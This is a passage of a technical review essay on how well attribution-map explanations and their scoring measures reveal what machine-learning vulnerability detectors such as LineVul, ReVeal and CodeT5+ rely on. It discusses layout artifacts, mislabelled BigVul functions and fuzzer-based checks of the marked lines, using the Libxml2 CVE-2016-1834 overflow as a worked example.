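The detector's score is 0.95 with both copies of the flaw present and stays at 0.95 if either one is deleted. It falls to 0.05 only when both are deleted. A map that marks only the first copy therefore marks a real flaw that the detector responds to, but its descriptive accuracy is zero.

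The detector is right to keep its verdict, because a function with one unchecked copy left is still vulnerable. Ganz and colleagues mention this problem briefly, saying that a good model may get a low score because it generalises well over its features and can withstand the loss of the top ones.

Removing more lines solves the problem only if the map also ranks the other evidence highly. A map that lists both copies first produces a drop of about 0.9 at the second deletion, while one that lists the first copy and then nine irrelevant lines produces no drop in all ten deletions. Anyone comparing the two detectors by these numbers would prefer $f$, whose best map highlights a logging macro, to $g$, whose map highlights a buffer overflow.

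### One model as source and judge

Ganz and colleagues trace the problem to using the model twice, as the source of the prediction and as the oracle that rates the map. They define an explanation oracle as any function that takes a map and rates the quality of its relevance values from 0 to 1. For descriptive accuracy, that function is built from $f$ itself.

Suppose that in the logging example the copy were safe and the macro were the flaw, because it writes a message into a buffer that is too small. The detector would be the same, so the scores in the table and the drops of 0.83 and 0.07 would not change. But the analyst would now need the map that marks the macro. Since the calculation gives the same results in both cases, they can't be evidence for one case over the other.

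Using accuracy instead of the class score adds outside information in the form of labels, but these don't help because a label only marks a function as flawed and doesn't locate the flaw. The labels also come from the same collection of code in which the macro is correlated with flawed functions.

The boat classifier that learned to recognise water has the same defect. A map that marks the water has high descriptive accuracy and one that marks the hull scores low, because the classifier doesn't rely on the hull.

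Ganz and colleagues also argue that a detector is a static analyser, because it reads code without running it, and they cite earlier work that recommends checking static analysers by running the program. They therefore judge explanations with a fuzzer instead of the detector. A fuzzer feeds a program generated inputs until it crashes, and whether the program crashes doesn't depend on what the detector learned.

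Detection and explanation are most tightly coupled in detectors that produce their own explanations. LineVul, which builds on a pretrained language model, and VulDeeLocator each contain an attention layer that ranks the code and is trained jointly with the rest of the detector. Ganz and colleagues report up to 400% better descriptive accuracy for these built-in explanations than for separate explanation methods. They suspect that the tight coupling makes the explanations more sensitive to artifacts the detector has overfitted to.

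That suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison changes two things at once, because LineVul and VulDeeLocator are also different detectors from the ones the separate methods explained. GradCAM applied to ReVeal also scored about as well as LineVul without joint training.

### The Libxml2 flaw line by line

Ganz and colleagues give a real example, CVE-2016-1834, a flaw in the XML library Libxml2 that involves two functions. `xmlStrlen` counts the characters in a string, and `xmlStrncat` uses that count to append a second string to the first. The table lists the important lines, numbered as in their listing, and the tools that marked each one. SmoothGrad, GradCAM and GNNExplainer are explanation methods applied to ReVeal, while LineVul produces its own map. Flawfinder is a conventional tool that searches for risky function calls.

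| Line | What it does | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Adds 1 to the counter `len` for each character | SmoothGrad |
| 8 | Returns the count | SmoothGrad |
| 14 | Checks whether there is anything to append | LineVul |
| 23 | Stores the count as `size` | GradCAM, LineVul |
| 24–25 | The patch: stop if `size` is negative | (absent from the flawed version) |
| 26 | Reserves `size + len + 1` characters of memory | GNNExplainer |
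| 31 | Copies the second string in; the program crashes here | LineVul, Flawfinder |
| 32 | Writes the zero that ends the string | GradCAM |

The counter in line 6 is an ordinary integer, which on most systems has 32 bits and can't go above 2,147,483,647. If a string has more characters than that, the counter typically wraps round to negative numbers and climbs again from there. A string of 4,294,967,291 characters, for instance, would leave it at −5.

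Line 8 returns the −5 and line 23 stores it. If the second string has ten characters, line 26 calculates −5 + 10 + 1 and reserves 6 bytes, although the joined string would need more than four billion. Line 31 then starts copying at position −5, which is outside the reserved block. With the patch, the function would detect the negative `size` in line 24 and return before reserving anything.

Deleting lines 6 and 8, which SmoothGrad marks, stops ReVeal from flagging the code, but deleting line 26, which GNNExplainer marks, does not. SmoothGrad therefore scores better on descriptive accuracy. Ganz and colleagues consider this misleading because they think line 26 is more useful. It is closer to the crash, and they argue that their fuzzer would rank GNNExplainer first in this example.

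The example is less clear-cut than that, because the integer overflows on line 6, which starts the whole chain of errors. Ganz and colleagues write that this line may be relevant, but later in the same paper they cite SmoothGrad's map of this function as a case where none of the marked lines help to locate or fix the bug. An analyst who saw `len++` marked in a function that returns an `int` would have a good clue to the bug.

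They also call line 8 a false positive, which is debatable too. Line 8 returns the wrong count from `xmlStrlen`, so it is part of the path from the overflow to the crash. They mention that the maintainers rejected an alternative repair, which would have changed the return type of `xmlStrlen` to `size_t`, a type meant for memory sizes. With a matching change to the counter, that repair would have fixed the behaviour of exactly the two lines that SmoothGrad marked.

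A line's distance from the crash depends on whether one counts lines in the listing or steps in the program's execution. In the listing, line 8 is 23 lines above the copy and line 26 is 5 lines above it. But when the program runs, it returns from line 8, stores the result, reserves the memory, checks that this worked and makes the copy, so line 8 is only a few steps further from the crash than line 26.

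ReVeal could still have flagged the code correctly for a bad reason. Perhaps it flags any loop that counts something, and lines 6 and 8 affect its prediction only because they belong to such a loop. Deleting those lines can't settle this. Running ReVeal on the patched code would be more informative, because the patch removes the vulnerability but leaves the loop alone. If ReVeal still flagged the patched code, it would not be responding to the flaw as a whole. The deletions were also unequal, with two lines removed for SmoothGrad and one for GNNExplainer.

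The GNNExplainer half of the example is more convincing. Line 26 is clearly related to the flaw, yet deleting it changes nothing, just as deleting one of two unchecked copies changes nothing in detector $g$. The example is therefore better evidence that relevant code can score badly than that irrelevant code can score well. Line 32 would be a better candidate for showing that irrelevant code can score well, since GradCAM marked it and the crashing program never reaches it, but Ganz and colleagues report no deletion test for it.

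A tool can also mark the right line for the wrong reason. LineVul marks line 23, where the crash occurs, and line 14, which is harmless. Its developers trained it on the lines that patches modify, and Ganz and colleagues suggest that it may have marked line 23 because patches often change length calculations. Flawfinder marks only the crash line, the best result of any tool here by Ganz and colleagues' standard, but it warns about a missing check on `len`, the length of the second string, when the incorrect value was `size`.

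### Where the claim comes from

*Hunting for Truth* says earlier work has shown that descriptive accuracy is sensitive to artifacts the model has learned, such as overfitted features. It cites two papers from 2021: a study of graph networks by Ganz, Härterich and others, and a paper by Zou and others on explaining detectors through heuristic search. Neither supports the claim as strongly as the word "shown" implies.

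Ganz and colleagues (2021) observed that many explanation methods concentrate on semantically unimportant nodes and edges yet have high descriptive accuracy. They took this as a hint that the detectors might have learned artifacts of the datasets instead of vulnerabilities. They did not test this by adding an artifact to the training data, or removing one, and checking whether the scores changed.

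Their best evidence comes from BGNN4VD, a detector they trained on Vulas, a collection of security flaws in Java projects. The table gives the area under the accuracy-drop curve for some of the methods, so higher is better.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy on Vulas |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 |
| GradCAM | 0.33 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.22 |
| Random ranking | 0.19 |

SmoothGrad had the highest descriptive accuracy, but among the top 10% of edges, it gave high relevance only to syntax edges, which record how the code is written, for example that `len` is an argument of `memcpy`. It also distributed relevance the same way in vulnerable and clean code. PGExplainer gave more relevance to data-flow edges, which Ganz and colleagues think a detector should need to recognise these flaws, but its descriptive accuracy was far lower.

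"Unimportant" here is a judgement about types of edges. The team had no record of where each flaw was, and deliberately designed the evaluation to work without one. They based the judgement on earlier research in which syntax alone could find only a few kinds of vulnerability. But a syntax edge can still be attached to the flaw, such as the edge between `memcpy` and its third argument in `read_name`. SmoothGrad doesn't score edges, so the team derived each edge's value from the two nodes it connects, and part of the pattern may come from that conversion.

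In one case from the same study, SmoothGrad did well on this detector. CVE-2019-18394, a flaw in the chat server OpenFire, lets an outsider make the server send requests to an address they choose. Using the 10% of nodes that SmoothGrad ranked highest, Ganz and colleagues could trace the address from the incoming web request to the function that fetches an image, and then to an `if` statement where one would expect the program to check it. This is only one example, but it is some evidence that SmoothGrad's high score on Vulas did not come entirely from irrelevant code.

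The pattern mostly disappears on ReVeal. The general-purpose methods again neglected the meaningful edges, but most of them had a descriptive accuracy of 0.10, well below the 0.18 of a random ranking. The exception was CAM, a simpler relative of GradCAM, which scored 0.29. Poor maps would explain the low scores at least as well as a poor detector would.

Another result from 2021 is some evidence against overfitting. Several methods assigned most of the relevance to the root of the syntax tree, which stands for the whole piece of code and is of no use to an analyst. When the team removed the root nodes, accuracy fell by only 8% for BGNN4VD, 5% for ReVeal and 0% for Devign. They took this as a hint that the detectors were not relying on the root, even though the explanations marked it. In this case, deleting the irrelevant parts that the maps marked had little effect, as it should.

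In their review of related work, Ganz and colleagues say that Zou and others look for important tokens by altering the code until the detector's answer switches from vulnerable to clean, and use descriptive accuracy to measure how well this works. Going by this description, Zou's team relied on the measure and did not test its sensitivity to artifacts. Ganz and colleagues object that such a measure allows no conclusion about veracity.

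The citations therefore lead back to one observation, which its authors had interpreted cautiously two years earlier. The claim doesn't depend on the citations, because the logging example proves that a map of irrelevant code can get a high score if the detector relies on that code. Neither the example nor the citations can establish how often real detectors do so, which is an empirical question.

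### Is the measure at fault?

One can object that nothing has gone wrong in the logging example. Detector $f$ does depend on the macro, so a faithful map should mark it, and a test of faithfulness should give that map a good score. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, most existing explainers for detectors look for the input features that contribute to the prediction, and the macro is such a feature. If the map that marks the copy had scored better on descriptive accuracy, the better score would have gone to a false account of the detector.

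The high score also helps developers find faults in the detector. A developer who sees `LOG_EVENT` at the top of a map might blame the explanation method and ignore the map. But if deleting the macro lowers the detector's score from 0.95 to 0.12, the developer knows that the detector is at fault and can look for the cause in the training data. A map that marked the copy would look sensible and hide the fault.

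Ganz and colleagues reasoned this way themselves in 2021, when they inferred from high scores on unimportant nodes that the detectors might have learned artifacts. This inference works only if a high score means that the detector used those nodes, so they were diagnosing the detectors with the same property of the measure that they later described as a weakness.

People also use the score to choose an explanation method for analysts, who already have the alarm and need to find the flaw. Some detectors include an explanation method for this reason. VulCNN, for example, turns code into images and uses a variant of GradCAM to highlight the suspicious parts. A buyer comparing two such products would see a clear winner in scores of 0.83 and 0.07, and choosing it would send analysts to the logging macro in one function after another.

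Ganz and colleagues had this use in mind in 2023. They said that past studies had advised against methods such as GNNExplainer because they judged explanations inadequately, and GNNExplainer did better in their own experiments with crashes. This criticism doesn't quite fit their 2021 paper. Although ranking by descriptive accuracy would have favoured Integrated Gradients for Devign, CAM for ReVeal and SmoothGrad for BGNN4VD, they suggested GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities, because these gave sparser maps and emphasised meaningful edges more.

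The objection is correct for a developer who wants to know what the detector relies on, and the reply is correct for an analyst who wants to know where the flaw is. They conflict only when the detector relies on something other than the flaw. In that case, replacing the detector would help the analyst more than changing the explanation method. If a detector responded only to the macro, no faithful map of it could point to the copy, and a map that did would not reflect anything the detector had learned.

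With a mixed detector like $f$, the analyst may be better off than the scores suggest. The copy has a small but nonzero weight, so a faithful map ranks it second, after the macro. An analyst who reads the ten highest-ranked lines will see the flaw unless the detector has learned enough irrelevant features to fill the list.

The developer has to look at the maps, because a published average of 0.83 would be the same whether the deleted token was `LOG_EVENT` or `memcpy`. Someone who knows the code has to recognise that a logging macro can't cause a buffer overflow. That macro is easy to rule out, but with a syntax edge or a common variable name, even an expert may be unsure whether the detector has found an artifact or a subtle sign of the flaw.

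## Do vulnerability detectors really learn irrelevant features?

Much of the evidence that detectors rely on irrelevant code comes from attribution maps. Researchers saw that a map marked code unrelated to the flaw and concluded that the detector had used that code, which follows only if the map is faithful. Other researchers got stronger evidence without a map by altering the code or the data and measuring how much the detector's answers changed. In the clearest case, some detectors trained on BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from 348 open-source projects, owed much of their accuracy to the layout of the code.

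### What the maps marked

Warnecke and colleagues read the maps for their four security systems as an analyst would. On VulDeePecker, many of the marked tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which they took as a sign that the detector had overfitted to its training data. This is weak evidence, because these tokens are also part of the syntax. A bracket, for instance, distinguishes an array access from a plain variable.

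On Mimicus+, the PDF classifier, the top features counted JavaScript elements, which makes sense because JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious documents and about 6% of the harmless ones. But the number of US-letter-sized boxes and the number of trailer sections, a structural part of the file format, also ranked high in the maps. The team considered both features artifacts. Trailer sections appeared in 97.7% of the malicious documents and 89.3% of the harmless ones.

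The same list of top features contains `pos_page_avg`, which is present in every document of both classes. The team had converted all features to yes-or-no values, so a feature that is always "yes" can't help the classifier tell the classes apart. Integrated Gradients can still give it relevance if the baseline is all zeros. `pos_page_avg` may therefore be on the list because of the explanation method, not because the classifier relies on it.

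The Android malware detectors had learned some sensible features. Drebin+ counted the permission to send text messages as evidence of malware, and some malware does use it to message premium numbers. For one malware family, DAMD's maps marked the instructions that intercept texts and phone calls. But Drebin+ also treated a touchscreen, a launcher entry and the internet permission as evidence that an app is harmless, although malicious apps often have all three.

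Later studies reported similar problems in more detectors. Pintore, Piras and colleagues summarise two from 2022 in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025). Arp and others returned to the VulDeePecker case in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, and Chakraborty and others published maps for samples from four detectors. The maps mostly marked code unrelated to the flaw. According to Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski in *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2025), Chakraborty's team blamed synthetic and duplicate training data, which had led the detectors to learn features such as variable and function names. The detectors did much worse on real code from GitHub.

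Counting words in the highest-ranked lines is a little more systematic than reading maps one by one. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) did this in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, using the top ten lines per function from seven detectors. The word "error" was 2.79 times as frequent in those lines as in the functions overall, "print" 1.78 times, "alloc" 1.52 times and "memcpy" 1.21 times. In one example, LineVul correctly flagged a memory leak, but its top ten lines did not include the line that allocates the memory.

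Only some of these words are clearly irrelevant. Many memory flaws occur in allocations and copies, and a line that returns an error can matter too, because programs often leak memory when they exit a function early.

### Scoring the overlap with known flaws

Three studies compared attribution maps with records of where the flaw is. Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, trained four detectors on D2A, a dataset whose labels come from the static analyser Infer. For each bug, Infer reports a buggy path, the sequence of statements that leads to it. For a path of 30 tokens, they took the map's 30 highest-ranked tokens and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. They averaged this score over four explanation methods.

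The median overlap was 5% or less for every detector. Since the two sets are the same size, at most about one in ten of the top tokens was on the path. The team also listed statements that could be vulnerable in principle, such as memory allocations, array accesses and pointer uses, and the median overlap with those was between 10% and 20%.

These figures lack a baseline. If a buggy path covers a tenth of the function, randomly chosen tokens would overlap with it by about 5% too. The detectors had also learned little from D2A. About 53% of its functions count as vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 score of about 0.70, and the best of the four detectors reached 0.68. Their attribution maps therefore can't show what a successful detector relies on.

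Pintore and colleagues tested detectors that were much more successful. They call their measure detection alignment and abbreviate it to DA, the same letters Warnecke's team uses for descriptive accuracy, but it measures something else. It compares a map with the known location of the flaw:

$$\text{detection alignment} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

Here $r_l$ is the relevance of line $l$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $g_l$ is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other. A flawed function that the detector misses scores 0. The table gives the results for detectors trained and tested on BigVul. Each result is a range over four ways of computing the attribution map.

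| Detector | F1 score | Detection alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.094–0.124 |
| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.085–0.121 |
| CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.078–0.122 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that most correct alarms are due to lines that are not vulnerable, but the detectors' low detection alignment scores alone don't establish this. Suppose a map of a 20-line function gives the one flawed line a relevance of 1 and every other line 0.3. The map ranks the flaw first, yet its detection alignment is only 1/6.7, or 0.15, because the small values add up. A map that gives every line the same relevance would score 0.07 on a function in which 7% of the lines are flawed, the median for BigVul according to Al Debeyan and colleagues. The detectors' scores are between 0.07 and 0.15.

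CodeT5 has more than twice the F1 score of CodeBERT, but its attribution maps match the flawed lines no better. The maps therefore give no evidence that CodeT5 is more accurate because it identifies those lines better.

In one of Pintore's examples, a function overflows at a call to `strcpy`, but CodeBERT, trained on the Devign dataset, gave high relevance to a `memcpy` four lines below. Among 10,018 vulnerable functions in that dataset, `memcpy` occurs 766 times, while `strcpy` appears in only 36 functions. The team suspects that the detector associates `memcpy` with vulnerability. Supporting this would also require knowing how often `memcpy` occurs in the clean functions.

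Al Debeyan and colleagues examined LineVul on BigVul in more detail. LineVul flagged 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test set. They used a version of Integrated Gradients, added up the relevance of the tokens in each line, and counted a line as contributing to the prediction if the total was positive. By this standard, 62% of the flawed lines contributed. In the body of the paper, they infer that 38% of LineVul's predictions were not based on the flawed lines, but the abstract gives 43%.

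The inference treats a finding about lines as if it were a finding about predictions. If a function has five flawed lines and three contribute, the prediction still rests partly on the flaw. A positive total is also an easy standard to meet, since about half the lines would meet it if their signs were random. The team also found that at least one comment line contributed in 39% of the correct detections. This is better evidence because comments can't cause a flaw, but the figure counts tiny contributions the same as decisive ones.

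### Changing the code instead

A more direct test is to edit a function like `read_name` and see whether the detector's prediction changes when it should. The table shows the results this test would give for three hypothetical detectors that all flag the original function.

| Edit | Correct answer | Responds to the unchecked copy | Responds to any `memcpy` | Responds to layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
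| Add the length check | Clean | Clean | Vulnerable | Probably vulnerable |
| Reformat the code | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Possibly clean |

The detector that responds to any `memcpy` uses a relevant but incomplete feature. Both this detector and the one that responds to layout fail when a programmer adds the check, so that edit can't distinguish them. Reformatting the code can, because indentation and line breaks don't affect what a C program does, apart from a few special cases.

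Imgrund and colleagues based *Broken Promises* on edits of this second kind. They suspected that artifacts come from control flow, naming and coding style, which many projects enforce automatically.

One example is a function from PHP that takes a value from a table and converts it to a number without checking its type. LineVul correctly flagged the function, but its attribution map marked the harmless line that creates a matrix, and within that line the tokens `float`, `{{` and `}}`. In the training set, these tokens occur together in 198 vulnerable functions and 67 clean ones. Only about 7% of functions are vulnerable in the version of BigVul the researchers used, so the combination is roughly 40 times as common in vulnerable functions as in clean ones. When the researchers reformatted the function and wrote some of its numbers differently, LineVul classified it as clean, although the flaw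 was still there.

The edit was not perfect. It replaced 0 with `0o0`, a notation that standard C did not have at the time, and such a strange token could itself have confused the detector. The main experiment included edits without this problem. The team trained detectors on BigVul and tested them on several versions of the same test functions:

- **Restyled:** a standard tool reformatted the code in the style of Chromium, Google, LLVM or Mozilla.
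- **Uglified:** they removed comments and replaced variable names with random letters, in one variant also deleting all unnecessary whitespace.
- **Obfuscated:** they also renamed functions, inserted useless statements and rewrote numbers.

To combine the results, they borrowed a formula from causal inference:

$$P(Y \mid do(C)) \approx \sum_{a} P(Y \mid C, A = a)\, P(a)$$

$Y$ is the label, $C$ stands for the features that make code vulnerable, and $A$ stands for the artifacts. Each $a$ is one version of the test code, and its weight $P(a)$ depends on the probability a generative language model assigns to it. The sum therefore averages the detector's performance over many ways the same code could look. The result is called causal accuracy. Its relative difference from the original performance is the confounding effect, which is zero if the code's appearance makes no difference.

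They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on vulnerable functions and its accuracy on clean ones. Guessing gives 50%. Ganz reprints the results in his thesis.

| Detector | Type | Original code | Causal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | Language model | 94.6% | 59.1% |
| LineVul | Language model | 93.1% | 58.7% |
| ReVeal | Graph network | about 63% | 64.2% |
| StackLSTM | Sequence network | about 62% | 64.8% |
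| CGIN | Graph network | about 61% | 61.6% |

The accuracy of CodeT5+ and LineVul fell below 60% after restyling alone. On uglified code without whitespace, they did no better than guessing. The uglified code is a less clean test, because a name like `len` can help anyone recognise a missing length check, as Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge. The confounding effect is about −37% for both detectors. *Broken Promises* mentions losses of up to 30% in one place and up to 60% in another, so the accuracy figures are a better guide.

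The team also trained LineVul on code split into tokens, which removed the formatting. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 65%, and restyling no longer affected it. If the detectors had learned the flaws and only failed to recognise them in an unfamiliar format, accuracy should have stayed at about 93%. So up to 28 percentage points of the original accuracy came from information that splitting the code removed. Part of the drop may have occurred because tokenised code looks unlike the code from which the underlying language model first learned.

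Results from another group also suggest that LineVul learned irrelevant features. In their 2022 study, Steenhoek and colleagues reproduced LineVul on BigVul with an F1 score of 0.92. In their 2023 study, they trained it on the same dataset but first replaced all whitespace between tokens with single spaces, and its F1 score was 0.39. They did not set out to test the effect of whitespace, and other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed. But a drop of this size is hard to explain if LineVul had mainly learned to recognise flaws. Whitespace might also be why CodeBERT scored so much lower than LineVul in Pintore's table, even though LineVul builds on CodeBERT.

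### Layout doesn't show up in a map

Restyling greatly reduced the accuracy of CodeT5+ and LineVul, but their attribution maps changed much less. In the original code, LineVul's top-ranked line was flawed in 40% of vulnerable functions, compared with 27% for a random order. After restyling, the figure was between 36% and 39%. For CodeT5+, it rose from 39% to between 41% and 45%. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that CodeT5+ bases its predictions on the correct parts of the code but still classifies it wrongly.

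A simpler possibility is that the maps could not show reliance on layout, because layout is a property of the whole function and a map gives one number to each line. Ranking the lines cannot show that the detector relied on the indentation of all of them. The maps also came from attention in the first layer, which may not reflect what decided the prediction.

Deleting ten lines leaves the remaining lines formatted as before, so if a detector responds to layout, its prediction might not change, and every map of it would score badly on descriptive accuracy. The logging macro could produce a high score only because deleting one token removes it. Names, comments and error messages are local in the same way, but the evidence that detectors depend on them is weaker than it is for layout.

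### Patched functions and doubtful labels

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2024) used the other kind of edit, which patches the flaw. The best detectors identified whether a function had a security flaw with up to 70% accuracy, but they could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions. For `read_name`, this would mean giving the same answer with and without the length check. Risse and Böhme identify overfitting to unrelated features as one of the problems. The patch test alone can't establish that, because a detector that relied on a relevant feature, such as by flagging every `memcpy`, would also fail. But the test does show that these detectors had not learned to recognise the flaws themselves.

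A result from Al Debeyan and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They added patched functions to BigVul as clean examples, deleted all comments, and retrained LineVul. Its F1 score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If the new test set contained patched functions, LineVul must have classified most of them as clean. It may have learned the difference from the new training examples, or it may have relied on some new artifact that distinguished the patched functions. The team reports no separate score for the patched functions.

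Removing the comments also revealed a problem with the labels. Many functions labeled vulnerable were then identical to their patched versions, so the supposed fixes had changed only comments. The team removed these functions, which reduced the number of vulnerable functions by 29%, from 10,900 to 7,716.

A function whose fix changed no code has no flaw for a detector to find. If the original test set had the same proportion of such functions, they made up about 308 of the 1,055 functions labelled vulnerable. LineVul missed only 118 of the 1,055, so it must have flagged at least 190 of the 308. The benchmark counted these as correct detections, but LineVul must have relied on something other than a flaw. This estimate does not use attribution maps, and it suggests that the mislabelled functions share features that a detector can learn.

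### Detectors that can't see the flaw

Some functions don't contain enough information to tell whether they are vulnerable. The program is safe if every caller of `read_name` checks that `len` is at most 64, but not if one caller passes on an unchecked length from the network, and the function's code is the same in both cases.

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed five years of papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that nine in ten define the task as deciding whether a single function contains a security flaw. They write that, as security researchers, they would often first want to know how the program calls the function. When whether a function is flawed depends on its caller, a detector that sees only the function can't reach high accuracy by finding flaws, so a high score would be a reason to suspect that it relies on irrelevant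 features.

The flaw can also be missing from the input because the function is too long. CodeBERT and LineVul take only the first 512 tokens as input. Steenhoek and colleagues (2022) noticed that such detectors sometimes classified a function correctly even though the cause of the flaw had been cut off. Al Debeyan and colleagues found that 69% of the flawed lines in BigVul are beyond the limit. The code before the cut might still contain relevant clues, such as careless memory handling, but a detector can't have recognised a flaw in code it never received.

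### Other projects

A detector that relies on features specific to one project should do worse on other projects. In the 2022 study, Steenhoek and colleagues trained six detectors on BigVul and tested them on functions from the same projects and from projects absent from the training data. On the unfamiliar projects, their F1 scores were 0.11 lower on average and 0.32 lower in the worst case. The researchers suggest that the detectors may have learned a project's style or naming conventions.

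New projects also have different kinds of flaws and different functions, so a drop alone doesn't prove that style was the cause. Imgrund and colleagues provide more specific evidence. They tested LineVul on vulnerabilities from Chromium and Debian that were not in its training data, and its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. This rose to 55% when LineVul was trained on tokenised code, and to 64% when it was trained on code converted to one standard format. LineVul therefore did better on new projects when its training data had fewer differences in appearance, as one would expect if those differences had misled it.

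Two papers from 2025 confirm that the wider problem persisted. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* reports that detectors did worse in tests on entire codebases than earlier results of up to 99% suggest. *Are We Learning the Right Features* notes that published results often fail to carry over to other datasets, and distinguishes code features that contribute to vulnerabilities from those that merely correlate with them.

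### Large language models

The language models in these experiments are small by current standards. The CodeT5+ model in *Broken Promises* has 220 million parameters, and the team trained it specifically for this task. Larger models might rely less on layout, since their training data includes the same kinds of code in many formats.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch et al., 2025) tested whether large language models rely on equally shallow features. Code metrics are simple measurements of a program, such as its length or its number of branches. A classifier given only these metrics found vulnerabilities as well as state-of-the-art language models did. Equal performance doesn't mean that the language models use the metrics, so the team also changed the value of a metric and found that the models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding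 amount.

Whether this is feature overfitting is debatable. Long and complicated functions give programmers more opportunities for mistakes, so complexity, unlike a project's indentation, is a real risk factor and would remain one in other projects. But an analyst can't use it to determine whether a particular function is flawed. The length check that fixes `read_name` adds a line and a branch, so a detector that relied on these two metrics would rate the safe version as slightly more likely to be vulnerable than the flawed one.

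Weissberg's result dates from September 2025 and applies to the models available then. It may not hold for newer models, or for systems in which a model can read the calling functions and run the program to check a suspected vulnerability. The result is also not fully independent of the earlier work, since three of the six authors had worked on *Broken Promises*.

For many large models, the evidence will have to come from tests of this kind. Steenhoek and colleagues left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their 2023 study because the models were closed, which ruled out explanation methods that need access to a model's internals. Tests that reformat a function, rename its variables or add the missing check need only the model's answers. They should use recent flaws, because a large model's training data may include an old flaw and its fix, and the model could then answer correctly for every version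 of the function from memory.

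## Do high-scoring explanations find the actual flaw?

To test whether maps with high descriptive accuracy mark real flaws, researchers need a second score that doesn't come from the detector. Ganz and colleagues got one by making programs crash near the marked lines. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, compared the marked lines with records of where each flaw is. Both teams concluded that descriptive accuracy is a poor guide to whether a map marks the flaw. Their results support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that high-scoring maps mark code unrelated to the flaw.

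### Checking a map with crashes

An ordinary fuzzer tries to crash a program by running as much of its code as possible, while a directed fuzzer tries to reach particular lines. Ganz and colleagues used AFLGo, a directed fuzzer. Before it starts, AFLGo calculates how far each part of the program is from the target lines, counting steps of control flow and function calls. It then spends more time varying inputs whose runs came close to a target, and becomes more selective over time.

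The team gave AFLGo the ten highest-ranked lines of each map as targets. They compiled the programs with an address sanitizer, which stops a program as soon as it reads or writes out of bounds. Without a sanitizer, an oversized packet in `read_name` might overwrite neighbouring data and cause no visible problem. They then replayed each crashing input in a debugger and recorded which target lines the program executed before it crashed.

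They calculated three measures from this. The first, crashes per path, is the number of distinct crashes and hangs divided by the number of distinct routes the fuzzer found through the program. The division is necessary because scattered targets make the fuzzer explore more code, so it finds more crashes unrelated to the targets. The second, breakpoint hits, is the share of marked lines that the program executes before it crashes. The third, crash distance, is the average distance from the executed marked lines to the crash. The team defines it as a number of executed statements but reports it in seconds.

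Suppose a map marks lines 3, 4 and 5 of `read_name`, and the fuzzer sends a 200-byte packet. The program runs lines 2 and 3, skips the early return in line 4, and crashes in line 5. It ran two of the three marked lines, so the share of hits is 67%. Line 5 is zero statements from the crash and line 3 is one, so the average distance is half a statement.

### The set-up

The team used GradCAM, SmoothGrad, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to explain the predictions of two graph detectors, Devign and ReVeal. On test data from the same collection as their training data, Devign was right 70% of the time and ReVeal 78%. LineVul (81%) and VulDeeLocator (68%) produced their own maps.

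The team ran the fuzzer on three programs it had kept out of the collection: Libxml2 (65 vulnerable versions), the Flash library Libming (69) and the image library Giflib (8). Each run lasted an hour, and the team repeated the experiment five times because fuzzing is random.

For comparison, they also aimed the fuzzer at random lines drawn only from functions known to contain a bug. This baseline is hard to beat because a detector has to identify the flawed functions itself. They also compared against AFL, the undirected fuzzer on which AFLGo is based, and the lines reported by two conventional analysis tools, Flawfinder and Cppcheck.

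### Which marked lines led to crashes

The table shows the share of marked lines that the crashing runs executed (higher is better) and the distance to the crash (lower is better).

| Source of the marked lines | Lines executed | Distance (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.48% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.06% | 0.077 |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.54% | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 10.04% | 0.088 |
| LineVul | 9.97% | 0.084 |
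| GradCAM | 9.26% | 0.097 |
| Random lines | 8.21% | 0.124 |

Every method did better than random lines on both measures. GNNExplainer's lead in lines executed is large compared with the variation between runs, which was less than half a percentage point. But the crashing runs still skipped about 85% of the lines it marked. Random lines would normally run fairly often once the program enters their function, so their 8% execution rate suggests that many crashes happened without the program entering most of the marked functions.

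Ganz and colleagues fitted the curve $a \log(t) + b$ to crashes per path over time $t$. A higher $a$ means a faster rise. Where the table has two values, the first is for Devign and the second for ReVeal.

| Source of the marked lines | Libming | Libxml2 | Giflib |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 2.15 / 2.06 | 0.48 / 0.21 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.14 / 2.16 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
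| PGExplainer | 2.00 / 2.04 | 0.23 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 0.70 |
| GradCAM | 2.01 / 2.09 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| LineVul | 2.12 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| VulDeeLocator | 2.10 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Random lines | 1.98 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| No targets (AFL) | 1.91 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Cppcheck | 1.54 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Flawfinder | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

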